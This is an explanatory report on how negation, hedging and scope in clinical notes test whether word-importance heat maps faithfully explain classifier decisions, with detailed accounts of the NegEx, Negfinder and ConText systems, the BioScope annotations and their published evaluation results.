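# Negation and Scope as a Test of Word-Importance Explanations

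## What word-importance explanations claim, and why negation tests them

A word-importance explanation gives each word in a text a number for how much it contributed to a machine-learning model's decision about that text. Terms like "no", "possible" and "history of", which are common in clinical notes, are hard to score this way because they change what other words mean.

Suppose a chest X-ray report contains the sentence "No evidence of pneumonia", and a model called a classifier predicts from the report whether the patient has pneumonia. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "No" is probably one token, while "pneumonia" may be two or three. From the tokens, the classifier computes an output, here a score for "pneumonia present". A good classifier gives this sentence a low score. An attribution is a kind of after-the-fact explanation that gives each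 token a number for its contribution to that output. Software often shows these numbers as a heat map, in which each token is shaded by its number, for example red if it raised the pneumonia score and blue if it lowered it.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes several ways to compute word-importance scores. Some methods delete or mask a token and measure how much the output changes. Others use the model's gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to tiny changes in a token's internal representation. Others fit a simpler model to the original model's behaviour near a single input. All of these methods return one number per token.

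A doctor would read the sentence as a single statement that the film gives no sign of pneumonia, in which the word "pneumonia" only names the condition in question. But if the heat map shows "pneumonia" in red and "no" in blue, the natural reading is that the classifier found one piece of evidence for pneumonia and one against, and that the evidence against was stronger.

### How "no" gets its meaning

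People who build software for clinical notes have names for the parts of such a sentence. The cue is the word or phrase that signals negation, doubt or time, which here is "no", or "no evidence of" if one counts the whole phrase. The finding is the symptom, disease or observation that the note names, here pneumonia. The scope is the stretch of text whose meaning the cue changes. *The BioScope corpus* (Vincze, Szarvas and colleagues, 2008) describes radiology reports and biology papers in which linguists marked cues and scopes by hand. In one of its examples, a kidney "without hydronephrosis" (a swelling caused by backed-up urine), the cue is "without" and the scope is "without hydronephrosis", because the linguists always included the cue in its scope.

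The cue changes the finding's assertion status, which is whether the note presents the finding as present, absent, possible, hypothetical, past or someone else's. One sentence can contain several statuses. In *ClinicalBench*, a test of how well language models answer questions from hospital records, Stinard (2026) gives a sentence in which the patient denies chest pain, the patient's sister had a heart attack at 45, and the doctor will consider a statin if the patient's lipids stay high. The chest pain is absent, the heart attack is the sister's and the statin is hypothetical. The high lipids, which the sentence mentions only in passing, are present.

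A negation cue such as "no evidence of" denies nothing by itself. Adding "pneumonia" makes a phrase that denies pneumonia, and adding "fracture" makes one that denies a fracture. Philosophers call the general idea compositionality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* entry, the meanings of a phrase's parts and the way they fit together determine the meaning of the whole. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Compositionality* entry describes the combining as a function that takes the meanings of the parts and returns the meaning of the phrase. Aristotle already described a denial as denying something about something, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's discussion of negation.

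The meaning of a sentence depends on its structure as well as its words. The notes "No effusion, pneumonia present" and "No pneumonia, effusion present" contain the same four words but contradict each other on both conditions. (An effusion here is fluid around the lung.) A model that gave each word a fixed weight and added up the weights would give both notes the same score.

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) make the same point about language models in *How Language Models Process Negation*. When a model completes "The Colosseum is in the country of", the words "Colosseum" and "country" can each independently make "Italy" more likely. This kind of account doesn't work for "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", because "not" can attach to any concept and so carries no information of its own about the answer.

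Many word scores come from additive methods, in which the scores sum to the difference between the model's output on the real text and its output on a baseline, an "empty" text with the words masked, padded or deleted. *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution* (Jin, Wei and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of "not interesting" in a film review. An additive method divides the phrase's negative score between "not" and "interesting", so the reader cannot see that the negativity came from combining the two words. The separate scores do not show this interaction, the part of the words' joint effect that is not the sum of their separate effects. Sun's reason for scoring pairs or groups of tokens is likewise that single-token highlights cannot capture interactions.

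### Faithful explanations and plausible ones

How bad the red-and-blue heat map is depends on what it is used for. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning process, from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. Earlier work often conflated the two, but an explanation can have either without the other. They worry most about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a plausible but unfaithful explanation, and mistakes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

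Negated text makes it easy to mistake plausibility for faithfulness. A doctor asked to underline the words that matter in "No evidence of pneumonia" will probably underline "no" and "pneumonia", and a heat map that colours the same two words will look right to her. Jacovi and Goldberg observe in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) that researchers often measure plausibility by how closely the highlights resemble those that people marked. But the highlights would match whether the model had combined the two words or only counted them.

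Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness should not be judged by asking people, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Usefulness is not a reliable guide either. They imagine a system whose heat maps highlight random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would do better with this system than without it, because the nicer-looking maps would appear when the model was right, but the maps would be unrelated to how the model reached its answers.

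They suggest treating a heat map as a claim that some parts of the input matter more to the decision than others, then testing that claim, for instance by erasing the supposedly important words and checking whether the decision changes. They also state, without necessarily endorsing it, an assumption behind such maps that different parts of the input contribute independently of each other. Negation violates this assumption about as clearly as anything in language, because the effect of "no" depends on what it negates if a model has processed the sentence properly.

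Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation will ever be strictly faithful, and they propose judging faithfulness by degree, asking whether a method is faithful enough for a given model and kind of input. Negated sentences are a natural kind of input to test separately, because a method could be faithful enough on "Large pleural effusion" and still fail on "No evidence of pneumonia".

### What an explanation would have to show

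To pass the test, an explanation must show that a cue acts on a finding, which finding it acts on, and what it does to that finding.

An explanation of a negated finding must at least show that the negation cue acts on the finding. Separate scores for "no" and "pneumonia" don't show this, because they fit both a model that combines the two words and one that treats every "no" as weak evidence against disease. To distinguish these models, the explanation has to show that "pneumonia" counts differently with "no" than without it.

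Most clinical sentences name more than one finding, so it also matters which one the cue negates. *A Simple Algorithm for Identifying Negated Findings and Diseases in Discharge Summaries* (Chapman, Bridewell and colleagues, 2001), which introduced the negation-spotting program NegEx, gives this example: "The chest X-ray showed no infiltrates and EKG revealed sinus tachycardia." The patient has no infiltrates (cloudy patches on the lung) but does have a fast heartbeat. A blue "no" would look the same whether the model had attached it to the infiltrates, to the heartbeat or to both. Sometimes the cue negates something that is not a finding. In "This is not the source of the infection", from the same group's *Evaluation of Negation Phrases in Narrative Clinical Reports* (2001), the patient still has the infection.

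A single importance score per word for one output also can't show how each word changes the meaning. Compared with "pneumonia" alone, the phrases "no pneumonia", "possible pneumonia" and "history of pneumonia" should all lower a classifier's score for current pneumonia, so a heat map could color "no", "possible" and "history of" the same blue. To a doctor, they mean absence, doubt and past time. Chapman, Chu and Dowling (2007), in *ConText*, an extension of NegEx, argue that software has to track whether a condition is negated, historical, hypothetical or another person's. The cue word alone doesn't determine which meaning applies. Vincze and colleagues cite a report in which swollen glands "cannot be completely excluded". "Cannot" is ordinarily a negative word, but the sentence expresses doubt. A model with a separate output for each status would allow a separate heat map for each, which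 would help, but the maps still wouldn't show which words the model had linked.

### A faulty model or a faulty explanation

Suppose the heat map shows strong red on "pneumonia" and almost no colour on "no". The model may have mishandled the negation, responding to "pneumonia", almost ignoring "no" and giving a high score. In that case the heat map is accurate and the model needs fixing. Alternatively, the model may have handled the negation and given a low score, but the attribution method failed to capture how the two words interacted. The explanation is then wrong, and an engineer who trusted it would try to fix a model that works.

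The output distinguishes those two cases, but it does not help with the red-and-blue map, where the output is low and correct. The classifier may have applied "no" to "pneumonia", or it may have learned a shortcut, that notes with many uses of "no" tend to come from patients without pneumonia. If it learned the shortcut, separate scores for the two words would be the accurate explanation. Changing the text to "No fracture. Pneumonia in the left lower lobe." can test this. If the score stays low, the model is probably counting negation cues. For such a model, an explanation that linked "no" to "pneumonia" would be false, even though it would look the most plausible.

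This is why Jacovi and Goldberg want to keep human-provided correct answers out of tests of faithfulness. People need to understand a model's wrong predictions as well as its right ones, and a test that rewards an explanation for matching the correct reading of the sentence will reward it even when it hides the model's mistakes. A label that marks pneumonia as absent can show that the model was wrong, but not that the explanation was.

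Zhou and colleagues found that openly downloadable language models often answer questions containing a negation wrongly even though some of their internal components process the negation correctly. This happens because later parts of the network favour a shortcut, which overrides the correct result. A wrong answer therefore doesn't prove that the model failed to process "not". A fully faithful explanation of that answer would have to include both the negation and whatever overrode it.

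### Why clinical text suits the test

To rule out competing diagnoses, doctors write down what they did not find. Radiologists do this to assure the physician who ordered the scan that a particular problem is absent. Chapman and colleagues used a simple program to detect negation in 42,160 reports that physicians at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center dictated in July 2000. The program marked between 39% and 83% of all clinical observations as absent, depending on the type of report. For pneumonia the share was about 75%. "No evidence" was the second most common negation phrase in the chest X-ray reports, after "no", and accounted for more than a quarter of the negations there. Negation is still common in radiology reports. In the 6,000 reports used in *Deep Learning Approach for Negation and Speculation Detection* (2023), about 15% of all words were in negative or speculative statements.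 One of the six criteria in *Evaluation of radiology residents' reporting skills using large language models* (2025) is whether the trainee left out an explicit mention of an absent finding that the final report had to add.

Some counts are lower. *Negation's Not Solved* (Wu, Miller and colleagues, 2014) compares four hand-labelled collections of medical text, in which under 10% to about 20% of the marked terms are negated. The shares differ partly because two of the collections also mark body parts and procedures, which are seldom negated. Even the lower shares leave plenty of sentences to test on.

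Those hand-made labels are also useful because they record whether the text negates each marked finding, so a researcher can check a model's answer without guessing what the sentence meant. The labels are not fully consistent across collections. Wu and colleagues note that one collection counts "afebrile" (without fever) as an absent finding while the other three do not, because the word contains no separate cue. A bigger complication is that a report may not mention a finding at all. A report that never mentions pneumonia usually means that the patient has none, but not always, as *Symmetric Siamese Networks for Longitudinal Chest Radiograph Change Detection* (2026) cautions about labels drawn from chest X-ray reports. A classifier may well give the same low score to that report and to one that says "No evidence of pneumonia", but only the second contains a cue for an explanation to account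 for.

Clinical negation is also comparatively easy. Physicians write to convey a patient's condition, and Wu and colleagues argue that this limits how they negate things. In the Pittsburgh reports, seven phrases accounted for 90% of the negations. An explanation method that fails on "no evidence of" is unlikely to do better on irony in a film review.

Mistakes about negation matter because "wheezing" and "no wheezing" call for different care. Vincze and colleagues mention that a hospital can face a financial penalty if it bills for a disease that its own report negates or lists as only suspected. Stinard, an emergency physician, describes how "patient denies" turns into "patient has" in current systems that retrieve passages from a patient's record and pass them to a language model.

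## How clinical systems decide what a negation covers

By 2001, researchers at American hospitals were writing programs that linked "no" to a finding, to help them search old reports for patients with a given disease. A search for "pneumonia" also returned reports with phrases like "no pneumonia", and most search software discarded words like "no" before indexing a text. Chapman and colleagues wrote NegEx, which is simple enough to run by hand, for a University of Pittsburgh system that selected groups of patients for research.

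### NegEx step by step

NegEx works on one sentence at a time. It first removes the punctuation, looks up the words in a list of diseases and findings, and replaces each match with a code. The list comes from the Unified Medical Language System, a large collection of medical vocabularies. NegEx takes the longest match, so "nonspecific viral rash" gets its own code rather than the code for "rash". Each finding is then a single token, however many words it had.

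The program then looks for 35 phrases, which Chapman and colleagues compiled largely by reading about 1,500 discharge summaries, the reports doctors dictate when a patient leaves hospital. Some of these phrases are pseudo-negations, which look like negations but don't deny a finding. "Gram negative" describes a type of bacterium, and "not ruled out" is a double negative that leaves the disease possible. NegEx lists them so that it can ignore them.

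A real negation phrase applies within a fixed window. Most phrases, including "no", "denies" and "without", negate every indexed finding that comes after them with no more than five tokens in between. A few, such as "unlikely", negate findings that come before them, within the same limit.

In the sentence "extremities showed no cyanosis, clubbing, or edema", NegEx indexes cyanosis (bluish skin) and edema (swelling). It correctly marks both as negated, although "cyanosis" comes directly after "no" and three tokens separate "edema" from "no".

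If the sentence instead reads "No cyanosis or clubbing but edema of both ankles", four tokens separate "no" from "edema", so the 2001 program would mark the edema as negated, although the patient has it. The first NegEx had no rule to end the negation at "but", as a person would. By its published rules, it would even negate the tachycardia in the sentence Chapman and colleagues use to introduce the problem, where a chest X-ray "showed no infiltrates" and an EKG "revealed sinus tachycardia", because only four tokens come between "no" and the tachycardia.

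Later versions added termination words such as "but". In ConText, which grew out of NegEx, a negation extends to the next termination word or the end of the sentence. This rule fixes the ankle sentence but not "no cyanosis and positive edema", an error from the 2001 test. Making "and" a termination word would fix that error, but then the negation in "no nausea and vomiting" would no longer cover "vomiting", even though both findings are absent.

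The window also causes the opposite error. In "No fever, chills, nausea, vomiting, diarrhoea, cough or chest pain", seven tokens separate "No" from "chest pain", so the 2001 program would treat chest pain as present. Chapman and colleagues give long lists like this as one reason NegEx missed negations. A wider window would catch the chest pain, but it would also reach more findings that the "no" does not negate.

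### What the tests of NegEx found

Chapman and colleagues tested NegEx on 1,000 sentences from discharge summaries that they had not used to write the rules. Half contained at least one of NegEx's phrases, and the other half contained none, which let the researchers see what the list had missed. Three physicians labelled the 1,235 findings in these sentences as present, absent or ambiguous. The labels seem reliable, since two physicians read the same 200 sentences and disagreed about only one finding.

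The baseline was a simpler program that the Pittsburgh system had used for two years. It looked for six phrases and treated everything from any of them to the end of the sentence as negated.

NegEx caught 77.8% of the absent findings (its sensitivity, also called recall), and 84.5% of the findings it marked as negated really were absent (its precision). The simpler program's reported sensitivity was 88.3% and its precision 68.4%. The real gap in sensitivity is smaller because both programs missed all 19 absent findings in the half of the test without NegEx phrases, but only NegEx's overall figure counts those misses. Counting them for both lowers the simpler program's sensitivity to about 83%. The percentages imply that NegEx wrongly negated 49 findings and the simpler program 132, while the simpler program caught only about 20 more real negations, so limiting the scope was clearly worthwhile.

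A third of NegEx's 49 false negations came from one bad entry on its list, "versus", which in "pneumonia versus bronchitis" expresses doubt about which disease the patient has. Without that entry, NegEx's precision would have been 89%. "Not" was right only 58% of the time, compared with 92% for "no", and its errors are harder to fix. Chapman and colleagues compare "We did not treat the infection" with "We did not detect an infection". The sentences have nearly the same structure, but only the first patient has an infection. No choice of window or termination word can separate them, because the difference depends on the meanings of "treat" and "detect".

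The list of pseudo-negations also had mistakes. It included "no further", so NegEx ignored that phrase when it described bleeding, even though the physicians usually judged the bleeding to be absent. This was the main reason NegEx missed 12 negations of bleeding. The physicians also marked hepatitis as absent in a sentence about a patient who received a hepatitis vaccine, although the sentence contains no negation.

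In the follow-up on ten types of report, Chapman and colleagues found that 97% of the 813 findings NegEx had marked as negated in a sample were absent. The figure in the first test was 84.5%, but the follow-up was easier. The physicians now counted patients' past conditions as absent, while confusing past and present conditions had caused some of the errors in the first test. The follow-up also checked only findings NegEx had marked, so it didn't measure how many negations NegEx missed. The least precise negation phrase was "not", at 63%.

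The follow-up gives more detail on how the phrases vary. "Denies" accounted for 21% of the negations in emergency department reports, but radiologists hardly use it because they mostly describe images rather than conversations with patients. "Not" accounted for about 1% of the negations in chest X-ray reports and 16% in surgical pathology reports, so we would expect NegEx to perform poorly on pathology reports.

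Gindl (2008), in *Negation detection in medical documents using syntactical methods*, describes another group's test of NegEx on pathology reports, in which precision was 84% in the "final diagnosis" section but 19% in the "microscopic description". Gindl attributes the difference to the more narrative style of the microscopic descriptions. Some of the errors probably had nothing to do with negation, because the program also had to pick out the right words for each finding, but even a score that accepted partial matches was only 29%.

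### Negfinder's small grammar

Also in 2001, Mutalik, Deshpande and Nadkarni at Yale published Negfinder, which uses tools designed for processing computer languages. Like NegEx, it starts by replacing medical terms with codes. A lexer then labels the negation signals, using more than 60 words and patterns, and a parser applies a small set of grammar rules to connect each signal to the terms it negates.

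According to Gindl, the lexer records whether a negation signal normally comes before or after what it negates, and whether it can negate several things at once. It also uses conjunctions to locate the signal. "Or" usually means that the signal came first, as in "no murmurs, rubs or gallops", while "and" suggests that it comes later, as in "murmurs, rubs and gallops are absent".

Negfinder had termination words from the start. Many prepositions end a negation, so in "no complications during surgery" the program negates "complications" but not "surgery". Words like "which" and "that" also end a negation. One note records an "absence of temperature sense which supports spinothalamic involvement" (damage to a nerve pathway in the spinal cord). The negation should end at "which" because the missing temperature sense is evidence that the damage is present. If there is no termination word, the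 parser ends the negation after three words, a limit the designers chose by trying longer and shorter ones.

To test Negfinder, its designers looked for mistakes in 60 documents that the program had already marked up, and found a sensitivity of 95.3% and a specificity of 97.7%. (Specificity is the share of findings without a negation that the program correctly leaves alone.) An independent reader then marked negations in ten documents without seeing the program's output, which gave a sensitivity of 95.7% and a specificity of 91.8%. The second test is better because people tend to overlook errors in text that is already marked up.

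Negfinder missed fewer negations than the first NegEx, but its specificity was lower, at 91.8% against 94.5%. These results are not directly comparable because the two groups tested on different documents. Some later summaries, including the tables of Wu and colleagues, list Negfinder's specificity as its precision, which makes it look far more precise than NegEx, whose precision was 84.5%.

Mutalik and colleagues also found that 92.5% of all negations contained "no", "denies" or "denied", "not", or "without". This fits the Pittsburgh result that seven phrases cover 90%. A program can therefore recognise most clinical negations with a very short list of cues, and most of the remaining work is finding out what each cue applies to.

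### Marking cues and scopes by hand

NegEx and Negfinder contain rules about scope, but their tests checked only whether the program labeled each finding correctly. Researchers who wanted software to learn scope from examples needed texts in which people had marked where each scope begins and ends.

BioScope, a collection of radiology reports and biology papers compiled by Vincze and colleagues, was the first to mark both cues and scopes. The linguists who annotated it made each cue as short as possible and each scope as long as possible. In "There is no primary impairment of glucocorticoid metabolism in the asthmatics", the cue is "no" and the scope runs from "no" to "asthmatics". The sentence could also mean that there is an impairment but not a primary one, in which case the scope would be just "no primary". The linguists chose the wider scope in such ambiguous cases.

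This example also shows that marking a scope differs from negating a finding. The word "asthmatics" lies inside the scope of "no", but nobody is denying that these people have asthma. Chapman and colleagues give a similar clinical example, "no change in the patient's jaw disease". The patient still has the disease, and NegEx treats "no change" as a pseudo-negation. A program that negated every finding within a BioScope scope would probably get both examples wrong.

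Some scopes contain no finding. For "negative chest radiograph", BioScope's scope contains only the word "negative", because the sentence doesn't include what the X-ray was negative for. Some negated findings also lack a separate cue because the negation is built into a single term, such as "afebrile" or "NAD" (for "no acute distress"). These made up 299 of the 3,609 negated findings in one of the collections that Wu and colleagues studied.

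NegEx's output depends on whether the user indicates which conditions matter, according to its project page, *negex*. If the user does, NegEx returns "negated" or "possible" for each of those conditions within the scope of a cue, and no value for a condition that is present. Otherwise, it returns the text inside the scope.

The organisers of a 2012 shared task at the *SEM conference on computational semantics marked scope differently. (In a shared task, several teams build systems for the same problem and test them on the same data.) They annotated stories by Arthur Conan Doyle, marking the cue, the scope and the event or property that the cue negates. In "He made no remark, but the matter remained in his thoughts", the cue is "no" and the scope is "He made" plus "remark", with a gap because the scope excludes the cue. BioScope's rules would probably give "no remark" as the scope, which includes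 the cue but not the subject and verb.

Annotators struggle to agree on exact scopes, even with written rules. In BioScope's clinical reports, the two annotators' agreement was about 91% on negation cues but only 76% on complete scopes, where both ends had to match. A chief linguist then settled the differences.

Early software had similar trouble. *ContextD*, a paper on a Dutch counterpart to ConText, describes a system by Morante and Daelemans that learned from labelled examples. One component identifies the cues. Three others predict whether each word is the first word of the scope, the last word or neither, and a final component combines their predictions. On BioScope's clinical reports, the system had a precision of 86% and a recall of 82%, but got only 71% of the scopes completely right. A later system by Cruz Díaz and colleagues raised that share to 88%.

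### Easy to tune, hard to transfer

Published scores for negation detection kept rising, and many people who worked on clinical text came to consider the problem solved. *BioN∅T*, which describes a searchable database of negated sentences from biomedical papers, reports that NegEx eventually grew to 272 rules, with 95.9% recall and 93.3% precision.

Wu and colleagues argued in 2014 that negation detection was not a solved problem. They argued that a detector is easy to optimise for one collection of text, by adjusting its rules or training it on local examples, but that this does little to show how well it will work at the next hospital. They tested NegEx's rules on four collections of medical text. They also built a program that learned from labelled examples, trained it on each collection in turn and tested it on the others.

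The program used the words near each finding, a list of known cues, and the grammar of the sentence. Grammar helps with sentences such as "no evidence of coughing, rales, or wheezing", where "wheezing" comes several words after "no" but is still grammatically connected to it.

The table gives the F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into one number out of 100.

| Method | SHARP | i2b2 | MiPACQ | NegEx Test Set |
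| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NegEx rules, unmodified | 62.3 | 82.1 | 71.3 | 95.3 |
| Trained on SHARP | 93.5 | 80.7 | 61.2 | 87.3 |
| Trained on i2b2 | 74.7 | 93.6 | 71.9 | 95.4 |
| Trained on MiPACQ | 72.9 | 82.6 | 73.6 | 59.3 |
| Trained on NegEx Test Set | 58.6 | 81.1 | 70.6 | – |
| Trained on the three other collections | 79.0 | 83.9 | 69.1 | 69.9 |

NegEx's rules scored 95.3 on sentences from the medical centre where Chapman's group developed them. The same rules scored 62.3 on SHARP, which contains radiology notes from the Mayo Clinic and breast cancer notes from Seattle. The learned program scored 93.5 on SHARP after training on other SHARP notes, but no more than 79.0 after training on anything else.

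More training data didn't reliably help. Training on i2b2, which consists mostly of discharge summaries, gave a score of 95.4 on the NegEx Test Set. Adding the other two collections to the training data lowered the score to 69.9. When Wu and colleagues trained the program on only a fifth of the i2b2 data, it did about as well on SHARP and MiPACQ as when they used all of the i2b2 data.

The exact scores for SHARP are uncertain because its test portion contains only 48 negated findings. MiPACQ mixes clinical notes with encyclopedia articles and questions from doctors, and the program scored only 73.6 there even after training on MiPACQ itself, so transfer can't be the whole problem. But for SHARP and i2b2, the gap in scores between training on local data and training on outside data is large and statistically significant.

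Wu and colleagues found no single cause for the pattern of scores. The collections define findings differently and follow different labelling rules, but neither difference explained it. The most useful clue in every collection was a "no" close to the finding, so all the programs presumably got the easy cases right. The usefulness of less common clues varied much more across collections. "Denies" in the ten words before a finding was the 13th most useful clue in the combined data but only the 1,195th in SHARP, where the radiology notes don't record what patients say.

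Newer methods have narrowed the gap but not closed it. *Deep Learning Approach for Negation and Speculation Detection* concludes that NegBERT, a neural network for finding cues and scopes, is unsuitable for radiology reports without further training. It also warns that NegEx is limited to single sentences, so it cannot use information from the sentences around the finding.

Hammerla, Lücking and colleagues (2025), in *D-Neg*, combined a neural language model with information about which words in a sentence depend on which others. They trained it to mark scopes in six English collections, including BioScope, the Conan Doyle stories, product reviews and comments on news articles. Its average score was 95.3 on the collection it had trained on and 88.8 on the others, more than twice as far from a perfect score. These figures aren't comparable with those of Wu and colleagues, because each is an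 average of the scores for words inside and outside the scope, and the words outside are easier. A program that marked no scopes would get nearly 50.

Sentence structure seems to carry over from one kind of text to another. When Hammerla and colleagues trained a version of NegBERT on the Conan Doyle stories and tested it on BioScope's abstracts, it scored 55.9, which is close to useless. Their own program scored 87.9 on the same test, though it made more errors on words deeper in a sentence's structure, such as those in a phrase inside another phrase.

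### A link with a value, and a number per word

These systems are all designed to produce roughly the same three-part answer: a cue, a target and a value. For the sentence about the X-ray and the EKG, the correct answer links "no" to "infiltrates" with the value "absent". It doesn't link "no" to the tachycardia, so the tachycardia counts as present. Some systems give only part of this answer. A scope system returns the cue and a stretch of text, and another step must identify the target. The program by Wu and colleagues returns the target and the value but not the cue.

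A word-importance explanation of a classifier that read the same sentence would give each of the eleven words a number. "No" might get −0.4 and "infiltrates" +0.3. These numbers don't show whether "no" applies to "infiltrates", and a score such as −0.4 doesn't label a finding as "absent". If the sentence had three cues and five findings, there would be fifteen possible links between a cue and a finding, but only eight numbers for the words involved.

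If NegEx wrongly links "no" to the tachycardia, anyone who reads the sentence can see the error, and a programmer can trace it to the five-token window. An importance score of −0.4 on "no" can't be checked this way, because it doesn't show what "no" negates.

NegEx's link is a claim about what the note means, whereas a word score describes what a model did with the note. So NegEx can't explain another classifier's decision, even if it labels every finding in the note correctly.

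Negfinder also displays its results in colour, with negation signals in blue and negated findings in red. It would therefore show "No evidence of pneumonia" much like the heat map at the start of this report, with a blue "no" and a red "pneumonia". But Negfinder colours "pneumonia" red because the finding is negated, whereas the heat map colours it red because the word raised the classifier's score for pneumonia.

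## Hedging, time and whose condition it is

The 2001 version of NegEx can only mark a finding as negated or leave it unmarked. In "The patient's father has a history of CHF" (congestive heart failure), it would find no negation, and a program that relied on it would record heart failure for the patient. ConText, the 2007 extension, also checks when a condition occurred and who had it.

Chapman and colleagues wrote ConText for a disease-surveillance program that searched emergency department reports for patients with acute lower respiratory illness. The program looked for 55 conditions, such as cough and pneumonia. ConText marked each mention as affirmed or negated, as recent, historical or hypothetical, and as the patient's or someone else's. "Historical" meant that the condition had begun at least 14 days before the visit. Every mention starts as affirmed, recent and the patient's, and ConText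 changes a value only if the mention falls within the scope of a trigger phrase.

### Triggers and scope in ConText

A negation runs to the next termination word or the end of the sentence. The other values normally follow the same rule, but each has its own triggers and termination words.

| Value | Some triggers | Some words that end the scope |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Negated | "no", "denies", "without" | "but", "however", "although" |
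| Historical | "history", "previous", "for the last 3 weeks" | "presenting", "complains", "today" |
| Hypothetical | "if", "return", "as needed" | "patient", "her", "because" |
| Someone else's | "mother", "father", "aunt" | "patient", "her", "presents", "which" |

In "History of COPD, presenting with shortness of breath", ConText labels the COPD (a chronic lung disease) as historical because of the word "history". "Presenting" ends the scope of "history" because the doctor has moved on to today's visit, so the shortness of breath is still labeled recent. "But" would not have ended that scope, because in ConText it ends only the scope of negation.

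Some triggers affect an unusually short or long stretch of text. "Previous" affects only the next term, while the heading "Past Medical History" marks every condition in its section as historical, even across many sentences.

Chapman and colleagues tested ConText on 90 reports in which one physician had labelled 1,620 mentions of the 55 conditions.

| Value | Cases | Recall | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
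| Negated | 773 | 97% | 97% |
| Historical | 98 | 67% | 74% |
| Hypothetical | 40 | 83% | 94% |
| Someone else's | 8 | 50% | 100% |

The negation scores are far above those of the first NegEx test, but this test was easier. It covered 55 conditions instead of a whole medical vocabulary, and an earlier step had already dealt with words like "afebrile". Only eight cases involved a condition in someone other than the patient, too few to draw much of a conclusion. ConText missed four of them, two because its trigger list lacked "family history".

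Time was the hardest property for ConText to identify. "History" can refer to years, as in "history of COPD", or to a few days, as in "No history of nasal congestion". ConText recognised "last 2 weeks" but not "the last couple of weeks", because its pattern required a digit. It also wrongly marked chest pressure that woke a patient "at approximately 2:45" as historical. More patterns would fix some of these errors, but not those in sentences like "When he sits up in bed, he develops pain in the chest", where the physician labelled the pain as historical although the sentence contains no trigger.

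Most of the errors on hypothetical symptoms came from scopes that ended too early. One patient was to return if she had chest discomfort "which was discussed with her, shortness of breath, and peripheral edema". ConText ended the scope at "her", so it treated the last two symptoms as ones she already had.

### The six classes of the 2010 challenge

In the 2010 i2b2/VA challenge, a shared task on clinical notes from hospitals in Boston and Pittsburgh, teams had to give each medical problem exactly one of six labels. The examples in the table come from *Beyond Negation Detection* (Kocaman, Gul and colleagues, 2025). The shares and the winning team's F1 scores come from *Improving Classification of Medical Assertions in Clinical Notes* (Kim, Riloff and Meystre, 2011).

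| Label | Example | Share of test set | Winner's F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Present | "the patient became hypoxic" (short of oxygen) | 70.2% | 95.9 |
| Absent | "no evidence of diarrhea" | 19.5% | 94.2 |
| Possible | "likely embolic from carotid artery" | 4.8% | 64.3 |
| Hypothetical | a painkiller to take as needed for "pain" | 3.9% | 88.4 |
| Conditional | "short of breath with one flight of stairs" | 0.9% | 26.3 |
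| Associated with someone else | "Mother suffer MI in her 50's" (a heart attack) | 0.8% | 82.4 |

The winner scored 93.6 overall despite weak results on the rarer classes, because nine out of ten problems are labelled "present" or "absent". A program that labelled every problem "present" would be right 70% of the time.

Possible and conditional were the hardest classes, and rarity can't be the whole reason, since the rarest class scored 82.4. Clark, Aberdeen and colleagues detail their own system's errors in the challenge in *Determining Assertion Status for Medical Problems in Clinical Records*. The system labelled 383 of the 883 possible problems and 112 of the 171 conditional ones as present. Across all six classes, 70% of its errors were problems wrongly labelled present.

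To recognise a conditional problem, a program often has to identify phrases that describe an activity or a trigger, such as climbing stairs or pressing on the scalp. The system's word lists missed many of these. Annotators also labelled two nearly identical sentences inconsistently, marking one patient's allergy to penicillin and other drugs as present and another's allergy to sulfa as conditional.

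Hypothetical problems and other people's problems were easier partly because of where they appear in a note. Of the 113 problems that the system correctly assigned to someone else, 104 were in a Family History section. It missed "Her brother had developed the typical rash", which was outside such a section. So the deciding cue can be a heading several sentences away from the finding, and an explanation limited to the finding's own sentence would omit it.

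Clark and colleagues also measured how much each kind of information helped their classifier, which adds up a weight for each feature. It scored 91.0 using only the words around a problem, each marked as coming before or after it. Adding the problem's own words and the section headings raised the score to 92.9. Adding information about cue scopes raised it by only another 0.1, which could easily be chance. The gain may have been so small because the component that found the scopes was trained on a different kind of text.

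So a model can score above 90 on this task without working out any scopes. For the simplest version of this classifier, a list of word weights would be a faithful explanation, because the classifier only adds the weights.

### Finding hedges

There are more ways to express doubt than denial. For the benchmark in *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) compiled cues from earlier research, real notes and discussions with a linguist and a clinician. Their lists contain 9 cues for definite absence and 30 for "possible", including "may", "cannot exclude" and "question of". In the 2010 notes, Kim and colleagues found that a question mark came directly before many of the possible problems.

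Linguists call such expressions hedges. The 2010 shared task at CoNLL, a conference on language learning, was about detecting them. Teams had to flag sentences containing uncertain statements in biology papers and Wikipedia articles. In a second task, on the biology papers only, they had to mark each hedge cue and its scope. As with negation, finding the complete scope was much harder than detecting a cue.

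Errors in hedge scope can be serious. One report in the i2b2/VA challenge listed a "question of pulmonary nodules in the chest", then fluid around the heart, then "multiple liver metastases". Clark and colleagues' system, which had learned hedge scopes from BioScope's radiology reports, extended "question of" to the end of the list and so labelled the spread of cancer to the liver as merely possible.

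### Several modifiers in one sentence

Consider the sentence "Mother had possible stroke, patient denies weakness." It names two findings.

| Finding | Presence | Certainty | Time | Person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stroke | Affirmed | Possible | Past | Mother |
| Weakness | Negated | Definite | Current | Patient |

ConText would label most of this correctly. "Mother" attributes the stroke to someone else, "patient" ends the scope of "mother", and "denies" negates the weakness. But ConText has no value for "possible", and it would record the stroke as recent because "had" is not one of its triggers.

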